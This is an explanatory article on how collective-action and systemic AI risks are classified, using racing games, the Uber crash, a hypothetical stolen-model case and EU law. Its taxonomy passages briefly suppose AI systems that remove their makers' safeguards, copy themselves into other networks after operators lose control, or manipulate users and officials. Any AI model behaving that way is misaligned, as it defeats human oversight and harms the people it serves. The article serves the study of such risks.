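# Collective-action and systemic risks from advanced AI: how they are classified, caused and diagnosed

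## What makes a harm from AI a collective-action or a systemic one?

Collective-action and systemic risks from artificial intelligence are risks of harm that require neither a malicious user nor a single defective system. For example, companies competing to build the most capable systems may cut short testing that every one of them would prefer to do, and a large number of trading programs may together bring down a market although each works as its makers intended. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study these risks alongside harms that have a clear culprit, such as a person who uses a chatbot to help make a poison, or a clear defect, such as a fault that makes a self-driving car steer into a parked lorry. The theory of collective action comes from economics and political science, and the theory of systemic risk comes mostly from the study of banks. Writers on AI often conflate the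 two theories, but they concern different problems and call for different remedies.

### Two developers and three months of testing

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each nearly finished a powerful AI model. Each can test it for three more months or release it now, and must decide without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the value of each outcome to the companies themselves, with A's number first. Higher numbers are better.

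| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing, because rushing gives it the market to itself for three months. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing, because customers sign up with B in the meantime, and 2 by rushing. So A does better by rushing either way. The same is true for B, so both rush and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each gain by confessing whatever the other does.

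Trusting B does not give A a reason to test. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Testing is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and rushing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Rushing is worth one point more at every value of *p*, even when A is certain that B will keep its word. For the companies to test, the payoffs have to change. If any company that rushed were fined two points, rushing would bring 2 or 0 while testing would still bring 3 or 1, so both companies would test.

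Now swap the 3s and the 4s. Perhaps a company that rushes alone runs a risk of public failure that outweighs a three-month lead.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, also known as an assurance game or trust dilemma. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag without a partner goes hungry. A now prefers to test if B tests (4 against 3) but still prefers to rush if B rushes (2 against 1), so there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If *p* is the probability that B tests, testing is worth 1 + 3*p* to A and rushing is worth 2 + *p*, so A will test if it thinks B is more likely than not to test. A needs assurance that B will test, for instance from an inspector whom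 both companies admit, and fines are unnecessary. Without that assurance, the companies may both rush because each doubts the other, even though both would rather test.

The arithmetic follows a rule that *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applied to AI companies: cooperate when the expected value of doing so, given one's trust in the other side, exceeds that of defecting. The paper adds that any change which solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. The distinction between the two games is somewhat less sharp when they are repeated, because companies release model after model and the threat of retaliation next time can give a prisoner's dilemma something like the payoffs of a stag hunt.

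Papers disagree about which table fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks), and objects that racing is not in the racer's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports an argument that the race between states is a trust dilemma, because racing raises the danger of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. The disagreement is largely about the value of rushing alone, which is 4 if the winner keeps its prize and disaster is unlikely, but may be 3 or less if a disaster would ruin the winner too.

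Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of two firms that share the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, restraint is the only one at high risk, and either can occur in between, much as in the stag hunt. A race may also pose no dilemma. In the game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both skip safety in a round get 2 points each, against 1 each if both take care. Mutual care gives a better overall result only once an unsafe player's accumulated risk of losing everything can exceed about 13 per cent. These figures are modelling choices, not estimates of any company's prospects.

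Public statements do not settle the matter either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh list Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among the industry leaders who soon voiced support. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather have everyone be careful than have everyone rush, so it too has reason to voice support. What a company does when it expects its rivals to hold back would be better evidence.

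### Who pays for care, and who enjoys it

The companies' payoffs leave out the harm to most of the people a bad model could hurt. Such harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's recall of more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault. A car that fails to stop can injure pedestrians and other drivers, who never bought it. Its maker has a commercial reason to protect customers, who can go elsewhere, but less reason to protect strangers unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the harm. AI can also harm many people who did not buy it. For example, when an authority buys a program that rates the risk of releasing defendants before trial, the defendants bear most of the harm from its biases.

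Safety can also benefit people who contributed nothing to it. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defined a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. Whether a good is public therefore depends on the group. A parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands. For AI developers, avoiding a scandal that would turn the public against the whole industry is a public good. If A's testing prevents the scandal, B benefits too, even though B tested nothing.

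Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, as many social scientists had assumed they would, even if all of them are rational and agree about the goal. His model case is an industry of many small firms. All of them would like a higher price, which requires the industry to produce less, but each gains by producing more at the going price, so the price falls. A firm that foresaw this and cut its own output would get the same low price and have less to sell. Olson made the same point about taxes, noting that despite the strength of patriotism, no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the underlying structure as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

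A collective-action problem arises when each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An older, stricter definition requires that each party gain by not cooperating *whatever* the others do, which fits the first table but not the second. Askell and colleagues deliberately loosened it to take account of what each party expects the others to do. The looser definition is more useful for AI because it leaves open which of the two tables applies.

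Olson was most pessimistic about large groups. He thought members of small groups may well provide some of a collective good voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for them all. There are few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, so his theory gives reason to expect that they will do some safety work voluntarily, but too little.

An externality and a collective-action problem can each occur without the other. A monopolist can pollute a river even though it has no rivals. A price war is a collective-action problem among shops, but it benefits their customers. Competition that lowers safety is troubling because it may combine the two, leaving the companies worse off by their own standards and people outside the industry bearing much of the risk.

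### Risk that belongs to the connections

Economists who study banks use the term "systemic risk" differently. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea through the financial literature. Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition concerns the breakdown of an entire system, as opposed to its parts. After the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz emphasized an event that causes successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. In general, systemic risk is the risk that harm spreads through, or arises from, the connections within a larger system. European Union law and some official reports use the term in other senses.

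Harm can spread through those connections in several ways. In contagion, trouble passes from one party to the next. For example, one bank cannot repay a second, which then cannot repay a third. A cascade is a series of failures in which each sets off another, as when local bank failures in the 1930s spread through the financial system. In feedback, an effect strengthens its own cause, such as when falling prices force investors to sell and their sales push prices down further.

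In shared exposure, many parties depend on the same thing, so its failure harms them all at once without having to spread from one to another. If ten hospitals use separate programs that each fail one day in a hundred, and the failures are independent, the chance of all ten failing on the same day is one in 10²⁰. If all ten use one program that fails everywhere at once, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so an inspector who visited the hospitals one at a time would not see the difference. Hacker and colleagues describe the same pattern in AI, where a bias in one leading language model appears in all the hiring, lending and content moderation applications built on it.

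Research on complex systems helps explain why such risks are hard to foresee. When the parts of a system are tightly coupled, a change in one quickly forces changes in others, so a small disturbance can grow into a large one. Studying each part alone will not reveal this, because the behaviour depends on how the parts are connected.

Collective-action problems and systemic risk can therefore each occur without the other. Suppose A and B both skip their three months of testing, and each flawed model harms only its own developer's customers. The fault lies in the incentives, and nothing has spread from one company to the other. Now suppose a retailer uses one program to forecast demand, a second to order stock and a third to set prices. The forecast is far too low, so the ordering program cancels deliveries. As the shelves empty, the pricing program raises prices, sales drop, and the drop feeds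 into the next forecast. This is a cascade with feedback, even though all the people involved work for the same owner and want the same thing. An enforceable agreement to be careful would help A and B but not the retailer, which needs a limit on how far one program can act on another's output.

Collective-action and systemic harms often occur together. A bank whose collapse would cause other banks to fail bears only part of the cost of its gambles, so it may gamble more than the banks as a group would like.

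### Causes, harms and the last link in the chain

A race or a tight connection is part of a mechanism, the chain of causes that leads to a harm, while the harm itself is the outcome. The same mechanism can have different outcomes: hurried testing might lead to an accident, the theft of a model, or no harm at all. The same harm can also have different causes, since an accident could follow from hurry or from slack management at a company without competitors. Lists of AI risks do not always separate mechanisms from harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sensibly distinguishes what it calls risk amplifiers, such as race dynamics, from the harms they make more likely. But it also includes accidents among the amplifiers, so anyone who adds up the entries risks counting the same problem twice.

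"Catastrophic" describes the size of an outcome and implies nothing about its mechanism. Grey and Segerie use the word for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow eventual recovery. They reserve "existential" for harms from which humanity could never regain its full potential, most clearly extinction. The one-tenth threshold is loose, because one of their historical examples is the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those then alive. "Affect" therefore has to cover much more than killing. Usage also varies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the catastrophe in their paper's title is an event that permanently ends two firms' profits.

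Within a mechanism, it matters which cause one names. The proximate cause is the one immediately before the harm, while a contributing cause is an earlier condition that made the harm more likely or worse. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone throughout the trip and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The board named her failure to watch the road as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency about automation as contributing factors, and traced all of them to a poor safety culture. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last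 link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, trace the causes further back. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Such pressures are structural causes, meaning features of a situation that make harmful choices likely no matter who is choosing. They compare the case to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

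Their test is to imagine one person behaving differently and ask how much of the risk remains. If the operator had been attentive, Herzberg might well have lived, but Uber would still have had cars on the road with the emergency braking off and weak supervision of their operators. The test can require evidence that is hard to get, though. Investigators could establish what the operator was doing from one night's records, but to show that competition shaped the engineers' decision, they would need to know why the engineers made it and whether they would have made it without a rival.

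## How do the main taxonomies sort risks by their cause?

The crash in Tempe looks like an operator's lapse, a decision by engineers or a product of competition, depending on how far back one traces its causes. Anyone who writes a taxonomy of AI risks, a scheme that sorts them into types, has to decide how far back to trace each harm. Four taxonomies that sort risks by cause differ on this, so the same event can fall under "misuse" in one and "AI race" in another.

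### From the machine to its surroundings

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous by time and by cause. A system may become dangerous before or after deployment. The cause may be people acting on purpose, people making a mistake, something in the system's environment, or the system changing itself. The two times and four causes give eight cells, shown here with examples from the paper.

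| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **On purpose** | A tester sabotages the code | A hacker reverses the system's goal |
| **By mistake** | Designers give it goals that clash with human values | It misunderstands a spoken command |
| **Environment** | Researchers extract an unknown AI from a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes a bit in its memory |
| **Independently** | It improves itself and acquires goals of its own | Now superhuman, it removes the safeguards its makers added |

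Yampolskiy's taxonomy has no cell for markets or rivalries. He was asking how a single system goes wrong, so by "environment" he meant things like stray radiation. He mentioned only in passing, among the dangers of self-improving systems, that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each of them is safe. He worried most about deliberate design, because a person who sets out to build a harmful AI can include every other kind of fault in it. He also conceded that most problems fit several cells, and he put each where he thought it was most likely to occur. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks with its own causal taxonomy, started from his scheme and revised it.

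By 2019 many writers on AI policy used a simpler division, into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. An accident meant the system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third perspective, structure, and asked what had shaped the choices of the people involved. They thought "misuse" and "accident" both drew attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies for that step, such as punishing the culprit or writing ethical guidelines for engineers.

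They also had in mind harms that are neither misuse nor accident. Their example is the European railways of 1914. In one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute this, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence. If it helped one state find another's missile submarines, the second state would fear losing its ability to strike back and might escalate early in a crisis, leading to a war that need not involve any AI.

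In those examples AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were equally interested in the reverse, where the situation changes what people do with AI, as it did at Uber. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. Taken at his word, he was describing a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

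Competition became a heading of its own when Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked which sources of catastrophe call for intervention. They named four:

- **Malicious use:** people use AI to cause harm intentionally.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or to hand control over to them.
- **Organisational risks:** accidents arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations that develop it.
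- **Rogue AIs:** people fail to control systems more intelligent than they are.

They call the corresponding causes intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, and they cite Yampolskiy for these labels. But several of the labels have changed meaning, so a reader who treats the two schemes as the same will misclassify many risks. "Environmental" now refers to competition, whereas Yampolskiy used it for cosmic rays. Accidental causes now include company-wide failings, such as weak security or a habit of suppressing internal concerns. A system that pursues a badly chosen goal now counts as a rogue AI with an internal cause, whereas Yampolskiy attributed the problem to a mistake by its designers.

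Hendrycks and colleagues separate organisational risks from the AI race because organisations can have accidents even without rivals. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, killing at least 66 people, although it faced no significant competitive pressure. I think this is the right reason to keep the two apart, since slowing a race would not have fixed the laboratory's problems. They also describe all four sources of risk as "proximate causes", but that label fits a race poorly, because a race can do harm only through somebody's decision, such as skipping a test, and so comes earlier in the causal chain than the decision.

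Sorting risks by cause can separate a deliberate act from an accident, even when a taxonomy of technical faults would group them together. Yampolskiy imagined a hacker who changes a plus to a minus in the goal of a medical AI, so that it tries to maximise the number of cancer cases. Hendrycks and colleagues report that researchers at OpenAI once made much the same change by mistake while tidying their code. The researchers were training a language model to give uplifting responses, and overnight it produced hateful and sexually explicit text instead. The distinction is useful because better security might stop the hacker but would not prevent the researchers' mistake.

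### Five questions, six types

In *TASRA* ("Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"), Critch and Russell (2023) classify risks by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. They wanted the scheme to cover every harm, so they modeled its form on fault-tree analysis, a method safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way something can fail.

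The method starts from the event one wants to prevent and repeatedly divides its possible causes. Suppose a fire alarm stays silent during a fire. If the detector did not sense the smoke, the fault is in the detector. If it did, but the signal did not reach the bell, the fault is in the wiring. If the signal did reach the bell, the fault is in the bell. Every silent alarm has one of these three faults, because each step divides the cases by whether something happened or not. Engineers can therefore be sure of covering every case without having thought of each one beforehand.

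Critch and Russell use a tree of yes-or-no questions to classify harm that AI has led to on the scale of a society. Answering "no" to a question assigns the harm to a type, and answering "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | If the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, military or social movement, identifiable as primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Employers and police both rely on a free program that predicts arrests |
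| 2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Hate speech that a company generated to test its filters leaks onto the internet |
| 3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | An email assistant learns that anxious users accept more of its suggestions |
| 4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable product that harms its users |
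| 5. Are they primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation | Criminals make delivery drones carry explosives |
| *(a yes to all five)* | Type 6: state weaponisation | A state uses armed drones for mass killing |

The arrest program shows how harm can occur without a culprit. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested, and they turn away innocent people who resemble past offenders. More of these people end up unemployed, and some steal to get by. The police also use the program, and because unemployment predicts theft, it directs them towards the unemployed. The new arrests are added to its data and make the next predictions worse. Critch and Russell also classify the 2010 "flash crash" as Type 1, because trading programs from many companies together briefly sank the US stock market. They include their story of a "production web" too, in which automated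 firms trade with one another until they no longer serve people.

*TASRA* criticises Yampolskiy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention. When several systems built for different purposes cause harm together, there may be no shared intention. Type 1 is meant to cover these cases, and the paper describes it as a hedge in case the other five types leave a gap. In a forum post about *TASRA*, Critch hoped the paper would make a case for "using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks", which he thought people outside that forum often undervalue.

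The logic is sound as long as every question has a definite answer, but some may not. In *TASRA*'s story for Type 4, employees object to what their company's product does while the company carries on, so whether "the creators" expected harm depends on which of them one asks. The question about accountability can also be hard to settle. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of why accountability for AI breaks down, describes organisations in which so many roles, teams and levels of management share responsibility that no single actor is answerable for the outcome. Critch and Russell would presumably answer yes for such an organisation, since a company is one of their examples of a unified group, but an investigator looking for a responsible person would have to answer no.

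The tree has a more awkward gap for collective-action problems, because none of its questions is about competitors. If developers A and B race, each is a unified group that created its own model, so a disaster with A's model passes the first question and is classified as Type 3 or Type 4, depending on what A expected. If A cut its testing because of B, that doesn't affect the classification. Critch and Russell do discuss competition, which drives their production web, but anyone using the tree to count the harms of racing would find them spread across several branches.

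### A stolen model in four taxonomies

An invented case illustrates the differences. A company has announced the launch date of a powerful new model. Its security team wants three weeks to review the servers that hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. The managers skip the review to keep the date. Two months after the launch, thieves log in through a former contractor's account, which the review would have found, and copy the weights. A criminal gang strips out the safeguards and uses the model to shut down hospital computers in several countries.

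In Yampolskiy's taxonomy, this case falls under "on purpose, after deployment", where he lists hackers who corrupt a finished system and people who order it to do something dangerous. If the thieves had come before the launch, it would have fallen under "on purpose, before deployment", where he puts the theft of unfinished code. The skipped review fits neither category because it did not change the model itself.

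Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call the last step misuse rather than an accident, because the model did what its users asked. They would also ask why the managers kept to the date. If a rival was about to launch, or if the managers' jobs depended on being on time, other managers might well have done the same, and replacing these managers would achieve little.

The case falls into at least two categories in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. The gang's attack is malicious use, and they list the theft of models by malicious actors under organisational risks. If the company kept the date because of a rival, the case also falls under the AI race. They describe a very similar sequence when they discuss how the risks are linked. If the company kept the date for a reason unrelated to competition, the AI race category would not apply, although every event from the skipped review onwards would have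 been the same.

The case is least obvious to classify with the tree. A unified group created the model and expected it to have a major impact, so the type depends on the third question, whether the company expected a substantial risk to society. If the managers realised that a theft could do widespread harm, the case is Type 4, wilful indifference. If they did not, it is Type 3, worse than expected. The gang does not affect the classification, because it did not create the model. Yet the paper's discussion of Type 5 is about AI that falls into the wrong hands and criminals who modify it, as happened here. Counting the gang as the creator of the altered version could resolve this conflict, but the answer would then depend on which version is being classified.

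| Taxonomy | Where the case goes | Fact that decides it | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, after deployment | What the thieves and the gang wanted | Criminal law |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, perhaps with a structural cause | Whether other managers would have skipped the review too | Rules that take away the reward for skipping it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, organisational risk and perhaps AI race | Why the company kept the date | Limits on access, better security and safety regulation |
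| Critch and Russell | Type 3 or 4 by the tree, Type 5 by the description | What the managers expected | Audits for Type 4, code that resists tampering for Type 5 |

The answers are compatible because they concern different people at different points in the chain, but they would lead a government to different policies. Under Type 4, Critch and Russell recommend outside scrutiny and systems that auditors can understand. An audit might have led the company to carry out its review, which would have left the thieves with no account to use. Under Type 5, they recommend research on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can separate its safety check from the rest. Obfuscation would have hindered the gang, though Critch and Russell thought the methods with proven security were still too inefficient for practical use.

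The tree's classification also depends on what the managers expected, which has a perverse effect. A company that never examines its risks may expect less harm, so it can more easily end up in Type 3, which sounds like bad luck, than a company that examines them and launches anyway.

### The quarrel over "accident" and "misuse"

The managers in this case knew they were taking a chance, but they did not want anyone to get hurt. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) is mainly concerned with people like them in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who intended the disaster. Krueger writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept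 some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. He believes that most existential risk from AI is structural in this way, "like climate change", and he asked others to stop distinguishing between accident and misuse without caveats.

Many replies were about what the word "accident" implies. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, said it made him think of industrial accidents, where the risk was often obvious and nobody had dealt with it. Steven Byrnes, also a researcher in the field, mentioned President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which assigned a great deal of blame. Others agreed with Krueger and noted that people who work on road safety have begun to avoid the word because it seems to excuse the driver.

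Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, made what I think is the best reply. He wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. If so, Krueger's preferred term, "structural", excuses developers more than "accident", the term he wants to replace. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but he worried that the language of blame leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

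Byrnes also defended the distinction itself. Newcomers often assume that a warning about AI killing everyone is about someone using it to do so, and he needs a way to tell them that he means a system whose makers wanted nothing of the kind. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. He later added that his main objection was to treating the two terms as a dichotomy, as though every risk had to be one or the other. Byrnes agreed with that objection and gave the example of a war in which both sides use advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire. In that case the systems do what their makers wanted, and neither side has to be a "bad actor". Their remaining disagreement was mostly about wording.

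When someone proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", Rob Bensinger, another participant, objected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would decide the warning was meant for other people. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like a broken plate.

Lawyers grade culpability more finely. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, lists five grades: intent, oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident (a harm nobody could have been expected to foresee). The gang acted with intent, and the managers were reckless or negligent depending on what they knew. One weakness of Critch and Russell's tree is that it takes account of what the creators expected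 but not of what they should have expected. Negligence and blameless accident therefore both fall under Types 2 and 3, although a court would treat them very differently.

### Is "structural" a kind of risk?

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* was written before Krueger's criticism, and he recommends it as a primer. It argues that "structural" is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Krueger's estimate that the large majority is structural is open to this objection unless he first defines a category of structural risk.

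Suppose, in the invented case, that the chance of the managers skipping the review is 1/2, the chance of thieves then getting in is 1/5, and the chance of the gang then doing great harm is 1/2. The risk is 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2, or one in twenty. Removing the pressure to launch, so that the managers always hold the review, would cut the risk from this route to zero. So would closing the contractor's account or removing the gang. Each cause is in this sense responsible for the whole risk, so the "shares" add up to 300 per cent. One can sensibly ask how much a given measure would lower the risk and what it would cost. Halving any of the three chances brings the risk down to one in forty, so the best place to start is wherever halving costs least.

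The post does allow for two categories of structural risk. One contains AI risks with structural causes, such as pressure on developers to trade safety for performance. The other contains risks that hardly look like AI risks, such as a nuclear war that becomes likelier because AI has made submarines easier to find. Both overlap with accident and misuse, but they also include harms that need neither malice nor incompetence. For example, competition could lead capable, well-meaning people to hand over control to AI a little at a time. "Structural" can reasonably name a category for such harms, because there is no misuse to punish or mistake to correct.

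The post had given the Uber crash as an example that also fits the description of an accident. A commenter objected that the engineers must have known that switching off the emergency brake would make the cars less safe, and had put looking good first. The post's writer largely agreed, and had come to think that the categories mostly added confusion. The writer thought it more important to recognize that when something goes wrong, the cause can be "malintent, incompetence, or the incentives", and is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a harm misuse if it came mostly from malintent, an accident if mostly from incompetence, and structural if mostly from incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean.

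This describes a single event better than any of the four taxonomies does. In the stolen-model case, the gang acted with malintent, somebody incompetently left a former contractor's account open, and the launch date created the incentive. An investigator can look for all three without having to pick one as the cause.

### What makes a taxonomy useful?

It is easy to make a taxonomy exhaustive without making it informative. Critch and Russell themselves point out that one could sort every harm by whether it happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. Any list also becomes exhaustive once it includes an "other" category, and Type 1 comes close to being one. It includes a stock-market crash that lasted minutes, a vicious circle between employers and police, and the slow takeover of an economy by automated firms. These mainly share the lack of a single identifiable creator. Aiming for exhaustiveness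 still did some good, because it made Critch and Russell include harms with many creators, which Yampolskiy's table had left out.

Exclusive categories are essential for counting incidents, since otherwise the stolen model appears three times in the statistics. In a list of precautions, overlap does little harm and may help. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), which goes through published lists of dangerous pathways in search of safeguards, treats the overlaps between them as useful because a safeguard missed under one category may turn up under another. A decision tree makes categories exclusive by stopping at the first "no", so it can miss later faults. If the detector and the bell are both broken, the fire-alarm tree identifies only the detector, and the alarm will still be silent after the detector is replaced.

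A taxonomy should above all guide action. Critch and Russell hold that one is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. By that standard, Hendrycks and colleagues have the most practical headings for deciding what to do about competition or a careless company, though the headings overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the best advice on when to stop looking for a culprit. Critch and Russell's tree is most useful when several groups built the technology, and Yampolskiy's table for faults in one machine.

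The three-part list of malintent, incompetence and incentives does not cover every cause. No enemy or rival was involved when the retailer's forecasting, ordering and pricing programs emptied its shelves. Connecting the programs without testing them together might count as incompetence, but each program could have passed every test its makers thought to run. The failure came from how the programs acted on one another, so to cover systemic risks, the list needs a fourth entry for interactions between parts.

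## What do official and research lists count as systemic risk?

Three programs that each worked properly combined to empty the retailer's shelves, and researchers who study complex systems call this kind of failure systemic. Official documents on AI mostly use the word differently. In European Union law, a systemic risk is a large danger that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models. In the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments set up after a 2023 summit, it is an effect of many people and firms using AI at once. A risk can be systemic in one sense but not the others, and in Europe the label helps decide which developers have extra legal duties.

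### The European definition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties to manage large-scale risk only on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definition, which has three elements:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
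- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", that is, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

A model can qualify as having systemic risk if tests show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Article 51* also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training on that scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were making models with systemic risk. The Commission can change the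 threshold so that it still identifies the most advanced models.

The number of calculations used to train a model doesn't indicate where people will use it. A huge model that hardly anyone uses is above the threshold, while a small program that ten hospitals depend on is far below it, even though their shared dependence is a systemic problem in the banking sense.

The word "specific" is harder to interpret. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Act most probably requires the most advanced models to make a harm markedly more likely or more severe. If "specific" meant that only those models posed a given kind of risk, very little would qualify, since older models can also help with a cyberattack, for example. They dislike the result, because a danger that is equally great in old and new models does not count, however great it is. Hallucination, the confident invention of falsehoods, also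 fits badly because it tends to become rarer as models improve. They cite a 2024 study that measured rates of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for GPT-4, both now old models. People may be readier to believe a better model's rarer inventions, but Hacker and colleagues think this argument would make hallucination count only in narrow circumstances. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status without changing, because newer models have overtaken it.

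They prefer the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its rules on systemic risk apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, regardless of how advanced their technology is. The law lists systemic risks without defining the term. The list includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, health and minors. Nobody has to prove an effect on the market. Critics have pointed out that, without a definition, platforms and regulators end up negotiating over what the list covers.

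Hacker and colleagues also propose their own criteria: how large the harm is, whether it is collective (more than the sum of what individuals suffer), whether it is irreversible, and whether it can cascade. They apply these to discrimination, hallucination and climate damage, and all three qualify. The criteria exclude isolated errors, but the test would have been more convincing if it had included a large AI risk that failed them.

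### Are the Code's four risks systemic?

In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) who want to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, guided by five broad types of harm.

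One can test whether these four risks are systemic in the complexity sense by imagining that harm could not spread from one victim or system to the next, and asking how much harm would remain.

| Specified risk | Harm without any spread | What connections could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | With a model's help, someone releases nerve gas in a railway station | A disease passes from person to person |
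| Loss of control | Operators cannot shut down the model that runs their factory | The model copies itself into other companies' networks |
| Cyber offence | An attack disables a power station | Neighbouring stations overload and the grid fails |
| Harmful manipulation | A model talks a minister into a disastrous decision | People repeat a falsehood to others who never used the model |

Much of the harm remains in every row, because all four are large harms that one model could cause or help to cause. Connections can make them much worse. The Code likewise lists "compounding or cascading" among six *contributing* characteristics of systemic risk, along with speed and irreversibility, rather than among the essential ones.

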